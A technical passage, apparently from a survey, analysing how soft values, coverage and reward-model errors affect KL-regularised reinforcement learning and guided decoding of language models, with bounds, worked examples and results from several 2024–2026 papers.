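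Zhou and colleagues conclude that the bound doesn't depend on $\beta$ if the reference model has a sufficient chance of solving the problem. The corollary has a stronger condition: $p$ must be bounded away from zero at every prefix the reference model can generate. Once a response contains a wrong final answer, $p$ is zero and $1/p$ is infinite. The original envelope is then $e^{1/\beta}$, so the bound again depends exponentially on $1/\beta$. This is probably a weakness of the bound more than of the method, since a classifier can easily learn to predict failure when failure is certain.

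### The guarantee for A*-PO

Brantley and colleagues bound the difference in expected reward between the optimal policy and the policies that A*-PO produces. Two of the three terms in their Theorem 1 shrink as the number of updates grows. The third comes from estimating $V^{\star}$ with $N$ rollouts per prompt:

$$\left(\min\Big\{e^{1/\beta}-1,\ \frac{1}{v_{\text{ref}}}\Big\}^2\ \frac{D\,\log(|\mathcal{X}|/\delta)}{N}\right)^{1/4}.$$

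$|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of training prompts, $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability, and $D$, the decoupling coefficient, measures how complicated the set of candidate policies is. The reference policy's success rate is at least $v_{\text{ref}}$ on every prompt. As in the corollary for Q#, a reasonable success rate removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$.

The theorem assumes that the candidate policies include the optimal one and that their log-ratios to the reference policy, multiplied by $\beta$, are bounded. The condition on $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the most restrictive in practice. Brantley and colleagues defend it with the example $v_{\text{ref}} = 0.05$, for which fifty attempts include a success more than 90% of the time, and they don't expect reinforcement learning to solve prompts on which all fifty fail. Their bound avoids the factor $A$ in the guarantee for Q# because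 they treat a whole response as one action.

The bound is far too loose to use for choosing $N$. With 7,500 prompts, $v_{\text{ref}} = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $D = 1$, the third term is 4.9 at $N = 8$, although rewards differ by at most 1. Ignoring constants, reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 45 million rollouts per prompt. The theorem does establish that the number of samples needed grows polynomially and that no special exploration strategy is necessary.

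One step of the proof, which bounds the error in $\hat V^{\star}$ by $\beta/v_{\text{ref}}$ times the error in the observed success rate, also fails for small samples. When all eight rollouts of the hard prompt fail, this bound is 0.10 but the actual error is 0.70. The step holds only if the observed success rate is not far below $v_{\text{ref}}$. The theorem probably still holds with a different constant, because its bound is too large to be informative at sample sizes where such failures are likely.

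### Subtracting the mean instead

If $\hat V^{\star}$ is unreliable on hard prompts, a trainer might do better to subtract the plain average reward. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) studies both options. Policy mirror descent, like OAPL, makes the latest policy the reference for each new round. The paper's PMD-PART method fits log-ratios to $(r - \hat V^{\star})/\beta$. PMD-MEAN, which was used to train the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models, replaces $\hat V^{\star}$ with the average reward of the sampled responses.

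In the analysis, PMD-PART has a threshold at about $n = 1/p$ responses per prompt. Above it, the squared error of the target is of order $(1-p)/(pn)$, but below it the error can approach $1/\beta^2$, which is 400 at $\beta = 0.05$. For PMD-MEAN, the sampling error is of order $p(1-p)/(\beta^2 n)$, or about 1.2 at $p = 0.05$ and $n = 16$ with the same $\beta$. Simulations at $\beta = 0.05$, with $p$ from 0.01 to 0.2, show the same pattern, and PMD-PART does much worse when $p$ and $n$ are both small.

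The analysis estimates each response's target from the other responses in its group, which keeps the target independent of the response itself. On a hard prompt, this makes the target less accurate. If only one response in sixteen succeeds, its target at $\beta = 0.05$ is 20 nats, because the other fifteen all failed. Including the response in its own average would give $\log 16 \approx 2.8$ nats, close to the correct 3.0.

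PMD-MEAN has an error that more samples don't remove, because its targets are incompatible with one another. At $p = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.05$, they ask for successes to become $e^{19}$ times as likely, which would push their total probability far above 1. The best-fitting policy has to compromise. Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t) - \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t),$$

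where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\lambda$ is a number that depends on the rewards. Using the mean therefore adds a second penalty, which rises steeply when a few responses become much more likely. Solving their equations at $\beta = 0.05$ shows how cautious the result is. One exact PMD-PART round would raise a success rate of 5% to almost 100%. One PMD-MEAN round raises it to 74%, and a success rate of 1% to 38%.

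In training with groups of 16 responses, PMD-PART was unstable and could collapse even at a much larger $\beta$, while PMD-MEAN remained stable. With Qwen2.5-7B, PMD-MEAN averaged 19.6% on AIME 2024 and 2025, compared with 13.8% for GRPO.

This seems to contradict the A*-PO ablation, in which the soft value beat the mean as a baseline. Two differences in the settings probably explain the conflicting results. A*-PO estimates the value with a large $\beta$ and trains on fresh responses, for which an error in $\hat V^{\star}$ causes no bias. Xu and colleagues use one small $\beta$ throughout and reuse each batch for 16 updates, so most updates use responses from an older policy.

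### A bound on the bias, and a test of more samples

Cheng, Lu and colleagues also train on old responses in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), but keep the soft value. Their method, CBPO, estimates $Z$ once per prompt from reference rollouts, then fits the same regression target to demonstrations, reference responses, and current and past rollouts. They prove that

$$0 \le \log Z - \mathbb{E}[\log \hat Z] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2Na^2},$$

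where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\exp(r/\beta)$ and $a$ is a lower limit on it. The bias in the gradient also shrinks as $1/N$. Training on the rollouts that produced $\hat Z$ adds another error of the same order, which leaving each rollout out of its own estimate would remove.

The bound shrinks with $N$ at the right rate, but it is uninformative at the paper's settings of $\beta = 0.2$ and $N = 24$. In the worst case it allows a bias of 113 nats, although $\log Z$ can't exceed 5. The bound is loose because it divides by $a^2 = 1$ where the approximate formula divides by $Z^2$. For 0/1 rewards, direct calculation gives a largest bias of about 0.57 nats, at a success rate near 2.5%, which corresponds to an error of 0.11 in the soft value.

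Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts used to estimate $Z$ while keeping the training responses and the timing of updates fixed. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rose from 42.4% with 8 rollouts to 44.2% with 16, 44.6% with 24 and 45.3% with 32. In A*-PO, by contrast, accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at about eight rollouts. The continued gain fits the explanation above, since CBPO reuses old responses and has a single $\beta$.

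Sampling more responses from the reference policy leaves less computation for training. With a total of 40 responses per prompt, the best of four splits used 24 for the reference estimate and sampled 16 from the policy being trained. It reached 44.6%, against 42.3% for a split of 32 and 8. The number of updates after each collection of responses also changed between these runs, so the best split may differ in other settings.

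### Larger β, fitted distributions and shared networks

Raising $\beta$ is the remedy that takes the least compute. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* treats the general version, called tempering, as the alternative to drawing more samples, because it brings the target distribution closer to the sampling distribution. However, raising $\beta$ also moves the estimate closer to the reference policy's mean return, and it creates a mismatch like the one in A*-PO if training then uses a smaller $\beta$.

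Fitting a distribution helps only if its assumed shape adds information. For a single prompt with 0/1 rewards it adds none, because the maximum-likelihood success probability is the observed frequency, so the fitted soft value equals $\hat V^{\star}$. Fitting can help considerably when rewards are graded. When $\beta = 0.05$ and returns are Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.2$, the soft value is 0.40 above the mean, and a direct estimate from a hundred rollouts is typically about 0.1 too low. Estimating the mean and variance and applying the Gaussian formula has almost no bias and a standard error of about 0.06, but the formula extrapolates to unobserved returns.

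A network, as in Q#, shares information between prompts and prefixes. If all eight rollouts for a prompt fail but the prompt resembles others that the reference model sometimes solves, the network can predict a success rate of 3% instead of zero. The prediction doesn't have to be very precise, because at $\beta = 0.1$ even a tenfold overestimate of the success probability raises the soft value by only about 0.23, compared with the 0.70 lost when all eight rollouts fail.

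Extra rollouts from one prompt steadily improve the direct estimate of its value, but they may do little to improve a value network that doesn't distinguish that prompt from easier ones. Such errors also tend to go in the same direction across many related prefixes, so averaging over those prefixes doesn't cancel them.

### Resampling partial responses

Sequential Monte Carlo can use an imperfect network without inheriting its bias in $Z$. It generates several responses in parallel and periodically replaces unpromising ones with copies of promising ones. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues learn a "twist" function $\psi$ that scores each prefix. The ideal twist is the average of $\exp(\text{return}/\beta)$ over the reference policy's completions, which is $\exp(V^{\star}/\beta)$. The procedure is:

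1. Extend each of $K$ partial responses, called particles, by one token from the reference policy.
2. Weight each particle by its new twist divided by its previous one. At the final token, use the actual $\exp(\text{return}/\beta)$ in place of the new twist.
3. Before the next token, draw $K$ particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
4. At the end, average the weights at each step and multiply these averages together to estimate $Z$.

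The multiplication corrects for the copying, so the estimate of $Z$ is unbiased even when the intermediate twists are poor, although poor twists increase its variance. Taking the logarithm still biases the estimate of the soft value downwards, but by less when the variance is small.

Suppose the hard prompt can be solved only with a particular approach, which the reference policy chooses 20% of the time and then completes successfully 25% of the time. Eight independent rollouts all fail 66% of the time. With an accurate twist and one resampling step after the choice of approach, if at least one particle has chosen the right approach, almost all eight continue with it. The chance that all eight fail drops to about 25%. The estimated success rate is roughly the fraction of particles that chose the right approach multiplied by the fraction that succeeded after resampling. Estimating 0.20 and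 0.25 separately takes fewer samples than estimating 0.05 directly.

Each resampling step can start only when all the particles have reached it, and the twist has to be trained. The final responses often share an opening, so they are less varied than independent samples. Sampling from the reference policy may require many particles, so Zhao and colleagues also sample tokens in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\psi$, which is how Q# guides decoding, and correct the weights for the change. With exact twists, every particle would then have the same weight and the estimate would have no variance.

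Zhou and colleagues argue for guiding the tokens alone, because importance sampling has higher variance. Guidance alone is simpler and avoids resampling, but it leaves the network's errors uncorrected, so the choice depends on how much one trusts the network.

Zhao and colleagues also bound $\log Z$ from both sides, which can reveal uncertainty that the spread of the sample misses. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate of $Z$ is, on average, a lower bound on $\log Z$. A related estimate, which requires one exact sample from the optimal policy, gives an upper bound. For the hard prompt at $\beta = 0.1$, a correct response found by repeated sampling is almost such a sample. Eight failures give a soft-value estimate of 0, while seven failures and the known success give 0.79. The eight failures are identical and so have no spread, but the wide gap between the two estimates shows that the soft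 value is still uncertain.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives simple criteria under which sequential Monte Carlo is accurate with a finite number of particles, and proves a limit on all particle filtering methods. In the experiments, the criteria predicted the sampling error well, but not always the accuracy of the final answers. Sampling closer to the optimal policy's distribution therefore doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

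Resampling can also raise accuracy without estimating a soft value. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) weights particles by the model's own confidence instead of an external reward. Using four particles instead of one raised the average score across four benchmarks from 49.3 to 52.1 for LLaDA-1.5 and from 51.9 to 56.4 for Dream-7B, but required generating four times as many responses.

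## What the reference policy's coverage allows

Every remedy for sampling error works only if the reference policy produces at least some good responses. The identity is exact however rare those responses are, so an optimal soft value can be well defined even when no practical number of samples is enough to estimate it.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a correct answer earns 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy answers correctly 69% of the time, because it multiplies the odds of success by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$. The optimal soft value is 0.116. But if we estimate it from 1,000 reference rollouts, 90% of the time they contain no correct answer and the estimate is 0. If they contain exactly one, the estimate is 0.31, nearly three times too high. A 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer requires about 30,000 rollouts. Lowering $\beta$ to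 0.05 raises the true value to 0.54, but a batch without a success still gives an estimate of 0.

### Measuring coverage

The natural measure of coverage is the ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference policy. A high ratio means that the optimal policy relies on a response the reference policy rarely writes. With 0/1 rewards and a success probability $p$ between 0 and 1, the ratio for a correct response is

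$$\frac{\pi^{\star}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}} < \min\{e^{1/\beta},\, 1/p\},$$

because the denominator is larger than both 1 and $p\,e^{1/\beta}$. The ratio is also never less than half of this minimum. For the 1-in-10,000 problem it is 6,878, and the two bounds are 22,026 and 10,000.

Two papers summarise the ratio with different numbers, both called coverage coefficients and both large when coverage is poor. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the ratio's largest value over all responses, which is 6,878 here. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use its average over responses from the policy they want to match. For the optimal policy this average is 4,731, and it equals $1 + \mathrm{CV}^2$, where CV is the coefficient of variation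 that governs the error of $\hat V^{\star}$.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, keep more detail. Their coverage profile gives, for each $N$, the probability that a response from the target policy has a ratio of at least $N$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi^{\star}}\left[\frac{\pi^{\star}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \ge N\right].$$

In the example, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is 0.69 for every $N$ from 1 to 6,878, and 0 beyond that. This profile is closely related to pass@N, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts is correct, which is $1-(1-p)^N$ for a single problem. Chen and colleagues show that choosing the best of about $N$ samples falls short of the target policy by an amount of order $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. In the example, the best of 1,000 reference samples is correct 9.5% of the time and the best of 10,000 is correct 63% of the time, compared with 69% for the optimal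 policy.

The profile is also at most the KL divergence of the target policy from the reference policy, divided by $\log(N/e)$. The divergence here is 5.7 nats, so at $N = 10{,}000$ the bound is 0.70, while the true profile is 0. The KL divergence is an average over log-ratios, so it doesn't determine where the profile drops.

### Where coverage comes from

A language model gets most of its coverage from pretraining, which minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the training text. But cross-entropy is an unreliable guide to coverage. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. If heads is rare and the training data contain none, the fitted model gives heads a probability of zero. Its KL divergence from the true distribution is then infinite, even though the only outcomes it fails to cover are the rare heads.

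Their main theorem generalises the example. When a model is fitted by maximum likelihood, the share of responses like those in the training data that it fails to cover shrinks as the data grow, and this need not happen more slowly for longer responses. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence grew in proportion to response length, while coverage didn't depend on length. During training, KL divergence kept improving even when coverage got worse, and for large $N$ the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did. So the checkpoint with the lowest loss isn't always the best reference policy.

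The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for very rare solutions, because it measures coverage of the training data. Chen and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the data's responses to a task are correct, an uncovered share of $\varepsilon$ can lower the success rate by up to $10\varepsilon$. By the same reasoning, the factor is 10,000 if only one response in 10,000 is correct. The model could miss that response and still cover 99.99% of the data.

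### How many samples any method needs

Foster and colleagues examine whether a better method could find the rare response with less sampling. They count separately how often a learner evaluates a reward and how often it samples from a model. They study policies that reweight the reference policy by the exponential of a linear function of $d$ features.

For these policies, good coverage is unnecessary if only reward evaluations matter. An earlier algorithm, XPO, needs roughly $d^2/\epsilon^2$ evaluations to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, however poor the coverage, but nobody knew how to run it efficiently. Sampling is different. Foster and colleagues prove that, when $d$ is large enough, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

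$$\min\{e^{1/(2\beta)},\ C_{\max}\}$$

samples unless it evaluates a constant fraction of all possible responses. $C_{\max}$ is the largest ratio, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof hides one good response. The learner can search the space of policies, which takes time exponential in $d$, or sample from the reference policy until the response appears. The factor of two in the exponent makes the bound weak at moderate $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ it guarantees only about 148 samples, up to a constant.

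Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs a number of samples proportional to $C_{\max}$, multiplied by a polynomial in the other quantities, and a number of reward evaluations that doesn't depend on coverage. It works as follows:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the reference policy, and evaluate their rewards only if the difference between their features points in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered.
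2. Fit a linear reward model to the evaluated pairs.
3. Reweight new reference samples by the exponentiated predicted reward, ignoring predictions in poorly covered directions. Evaluate the selected responses, refit, and repeat.

This is useful when a reward requires a human judgement or a slow proof checker. It doesn't help with the 1-in-10,000 problem, where sampling is the bottleneck. The paper includes no tests of it on a language model.

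Working step by step can reduce the number of samples much further. Suppose the 1-in-10,000 solution consists of four steps, each of which the reference model takes one time in ten. The ratio for the whole response is 6,878, but the optimal policy never makes a step more than ten times as likely as the reference model does. A decoder with exact soft values could therefore draw about ten candidates per step, or forty in all. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm for which the number of samples depends on the largest ratio for a single token instead of the whole response. It requires that the optimal policy's token probabilities have the same linear form and that the learner can restart from any earlier prefix. Without such structure, the learner still has to learn the value of the first step, and the reference policy's rollouts provide information about that value only when all four steps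 succeed.

### Value errors where guidance leads

A learned value function has a different coverage problem, because it can be wrong on the prefixes that guidance reaches. Small errors also accumulate over a long response.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* illustrates this accumulation with a model that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random and a target that excludes every response containing *c*. The correct guided policy writes *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the last letter is *a*. The guided policy then writes *a* 52.4% of the time. The total variation distance between the guided and correct distributions is about 0.37 at 400 letters and 0.98 at 10,000 letters, where they barely overlap. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 10% error in $\exp(Q^{\star}/\beta)$ corresponds to an error of less than 0.01 in $Q^{\star}$.

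An estimate can also be accurate but come too late to guide a choice. In another example from the paper, the reward is the fraction of 1s in a binary string, and the value estimate at each prefix ignores the latest digit. The estimate is therefore the same whether that digit is 0 or 1, so guidance reproduces the reference policy. When $\beta$ is one over the string's length, the reference policy scores 0.50 on the penalised objective and the optimal policy scores 0.62.

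The late estimate is still useful, because one step later it shows whether the last choice was good. The paper's algorithm, VGB, uses this by letting the decoder delete text. From any prefix it can append a token, with weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ times the estimated $\exp(Q^{\star}/\beta)$, or remove the last token, with weight equal to the estimate for the current prefix. It stays put half the time, which the convergence proof requires. If the final scores are exact and every other estimate is within a constant factor of the truth, complete responses follow the optimal policy's distribution in the long run, though errors in the intermediate estimates slow the process down.

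VGB's basic guarantee requires a number of steps that grows with the cube of the response's length, or with its square after a refinement. For 1,000 tokens the cube is a billion, so long responses would need steps that each cover a block of text rather than a single token. The experiments were small. In one, a 0.5B model wrote test cases for Python functions, and VGB cut the error in the distribution of test-case lengths by about a quarter compared with ordinary guidance, with almost the same proportion of distinct outputs. On a bracket-matching task, VGB achieved a combination of accuracy and diversity that no setting of two block-based methods beat on both measures.

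Averaging a value estimate's errors over the reference model's own text can hide the most important ones. The paper constructs responses of $H$ binary tokens in which the optimal policy always starts with $H/2$ zeros and then, at least half the time, writes one secret string. For $H = 40$, an estimate that is accurate except that it contains no information about the secret string has an average relative error of at most about one in a million under the reference policy, because that policy almost never writes the opening zeros. A method that relies on this estimate still has to guess the string from about a million possibilities. Q# reduces this risk by collecting its training prefixes from the guided policy, but that policy has to reach the relevant prefixes before the data can include them.

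The errors in a value estimate don't accumulate with length if the estimate is the exact value function of a slightly different reward. Values defined through a policy's log-ratios have this property automatically, whereas a separately trained network generally doesn't. For very long responses, this favours training a policy over guiding one, provided that training fits the values equally well.

### High scores that are mistakes

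A reward model, like a value network, can be wrong about a rare response, and exponentiation gives the most weight to the highest scores even when they are wrong. In the 1-in-10,000 problem, for example, the reward model might also give a score of 1 to some wrong responses, which the reference model writes once in 1,000 attempts. It would still be right about 99.9% of the reference model's responses. But at $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy for these scores would write a wrongly approved response 87% of the time and a correct one 9% of the time. The exponentiated average would be 0.32, compared with the true soft value of 0.116.

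Coverage limits how large such errors can be, on average, under other policies. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on responses from any other policy $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}$, where $C^{\pi}$ is the average ratio of $\pi$ to the reference policy. Here that bound is 0.92, and the actual average error is 0.87. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this dependence on coverage. For any coverage coefficient $C$ of at least 16, every method loses at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ of true reward on some problem. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$, the loss is at least about 0.08.

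Best-of-$N$ sampling has the same weakness. Huang and colleagues bound its loss by a term that shrinks as $C/N$, for the chance of missing good responses, plus a term that grows as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, for the chance of finding a mistaken score. Beyond some $N$, extra samples do harm. Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the χ²-divergence, which leads to the policy

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\{0,\ (\hat r(y) - \lambda)/\beta\}.$$

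Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. In the problem with wrongly approved responses, this policy at $\beta = 0.1$ makes every approved response about 11 times as likely, so the wrong ones reach only 1.1% and the correct ones 0.11%. Because the scores don't distinguish the two groups, the policy limits the damage only by making less use of the reward model.

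The table gives Huang and colleagues' results for Phi-3-Mini as the percentage change in accuracy from the unguided model. Best-of-$N$ used 8,192 samples, and the χ² method used the best $\beta$ they tried.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, χ² method | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, χ² method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
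| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The margins of error are about one point on GSM8K and four on MATH, so the only clear difference is for the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-$N$ with a large $N$ gave worse answers than no selection.

Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can't match their guarantee at any $\beta$, and that rejection sampling from the KL-regularised optimum requires at least $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$ draws, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward. But $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$ is an upper limit on the ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference policy's. In the 1-in-10,000 example, the ratio is 6,878 and the limit is 22,026.

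Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, use a measure of reward error that fits the KL penalty more closely. Their tilted error, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp((r - \hat r)^2/\beta)]$, is the exponentiated average of the squared error between the true reward $r$ and the score $\hat r$. It rises from the mean squared error at large $\beta$ to the worst squared error as $\beta$ approaches zero. They define it for rewards rescaled to be uniform under the reference policy, but here we can apply it to the raw scores in the example above. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.31, while the mean squared error is 0.001. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave under a weak penalty.

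Judges of partial solutions have similar faults. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) cites recent findings that these judges overrate unfinished work and that widening a search they guide doesn't always help. Its method accepts or resamples each step with probabilities that depend on the scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring step.

### Can training go beyond the reference model?

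Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes its existing solutions more frequent. A model with a softmax output gives every token some probability, so no solution is strictly impossible for it. The dispute is about solutions too rare to appear in any practical number of attempts.

The optimal policy under the penalised objective succeeds at least half the time whenever the reference model's odds of success are at least $e^{-1/\beta}$. This threshold is about one in 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and one in 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. At small $\beta$, training is therefore limited by whether it ever samples a success.

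Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with automatically checked rewards, on maths, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

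Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results on maths, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly. Code tests, which are difficult to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. There is less evidence for the further claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning paths, because the probability analysis behind it covers only two problems.

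The decline at many attempts must come from how training approximates the optimal policy, not from the objective. An exactly optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every problem, so it does at least as well as the reference model at any number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. A problem with no correct rollout provides nothing to reinforce, and as training on other problems makes the model's outputs less varied, the model can lose its rare solutions to that problem. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the rollouts per prompt from eight to 32 helped slightly. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but lowered accuracy at 128 attempts considerably, so including a penalty doesn't guarantee that the trained model keeps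 the reference model's coverage.

However, training doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve in a few dozen attempts. In the long-response experiment by Brantley and colleagues, the untrained 1.5B model solved 42.5% of 120 competition problems within 32 attempts, and the trained models solved 49% to 55%, depending on the method. This doesn't directly contradict Yue and colleagues, since a base model might still catch up with more attempts, and some of the gain could come from responses that now finish within the length limit.

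The curriculum paper argues that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve if some outside structure first makes the reward informative. It proposes testing whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model never solved, given the same large number of attempts. Yue and colleagues accept that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, passes a test of this kind. Their distilled 7B model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Their evidence against reinforcement learning comes from models of up to 32B parameters and fairly short training runs, and they leave open whether much more training would change the result.

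### Moving the reference policy in stages

A trainer can also take small steps and use each improved policy as the reference for the next round, as OAPL does. In the 1-in-10,000 problem, five exact rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ produce the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.1$. The table gives the number of rollouts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

| Rounds completed | Success rate | Rollouts needed |
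|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.07% | 4,100 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 550 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 76 |
| 4 | 23% | 12 |
| 5 | 69% | 3 |

Training in stages reduces the number of samples needed for later successes, but the first success takes as many as before. The soft value at the start of the first round is only 0.0003, so an estimate of 0 is almost right, but the batch that produces it contains no successes to learn from. The early rounds need another source of successes, such as easier problems whose solutions carry over to harder ones.

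Partial credit also helps, but it changes the objective. Suppose each of the four steps in the earlier version of the problem earns 0.25. One rollout in ten now earns some reward, so training can begin at once. But the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ completes the whole solution only 31% of the time, compared with 69% without partial credit, because it also makes partial solutions more likely.

Even with the reward unchanged, each extra round of training weakens the penalty relative to the original model. To keep the original objective at a given $\beta$, a trainer who plans $K$ rounds therefore has to use $K\beta$ in each and stop after the last. Extra rounds also raise the probability of responses that the reward model wrongly approves, along with those it rightly approves. With the reward model that wrongly approves one response in 1,000, those responses make up 0.7% of the output after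 one round at $\beta = 0.5$ and 87% after five.

These calculations assume that each round is computed exactly. In practice, a round uses a finite batch, which can by chance make a rare solution even rarer. The next round's penalty is then measured from that reduced probability, so it penalises the policy for recovering the solution. A penalty measured from the original model would instead pull the solution's probability back towards its original value.
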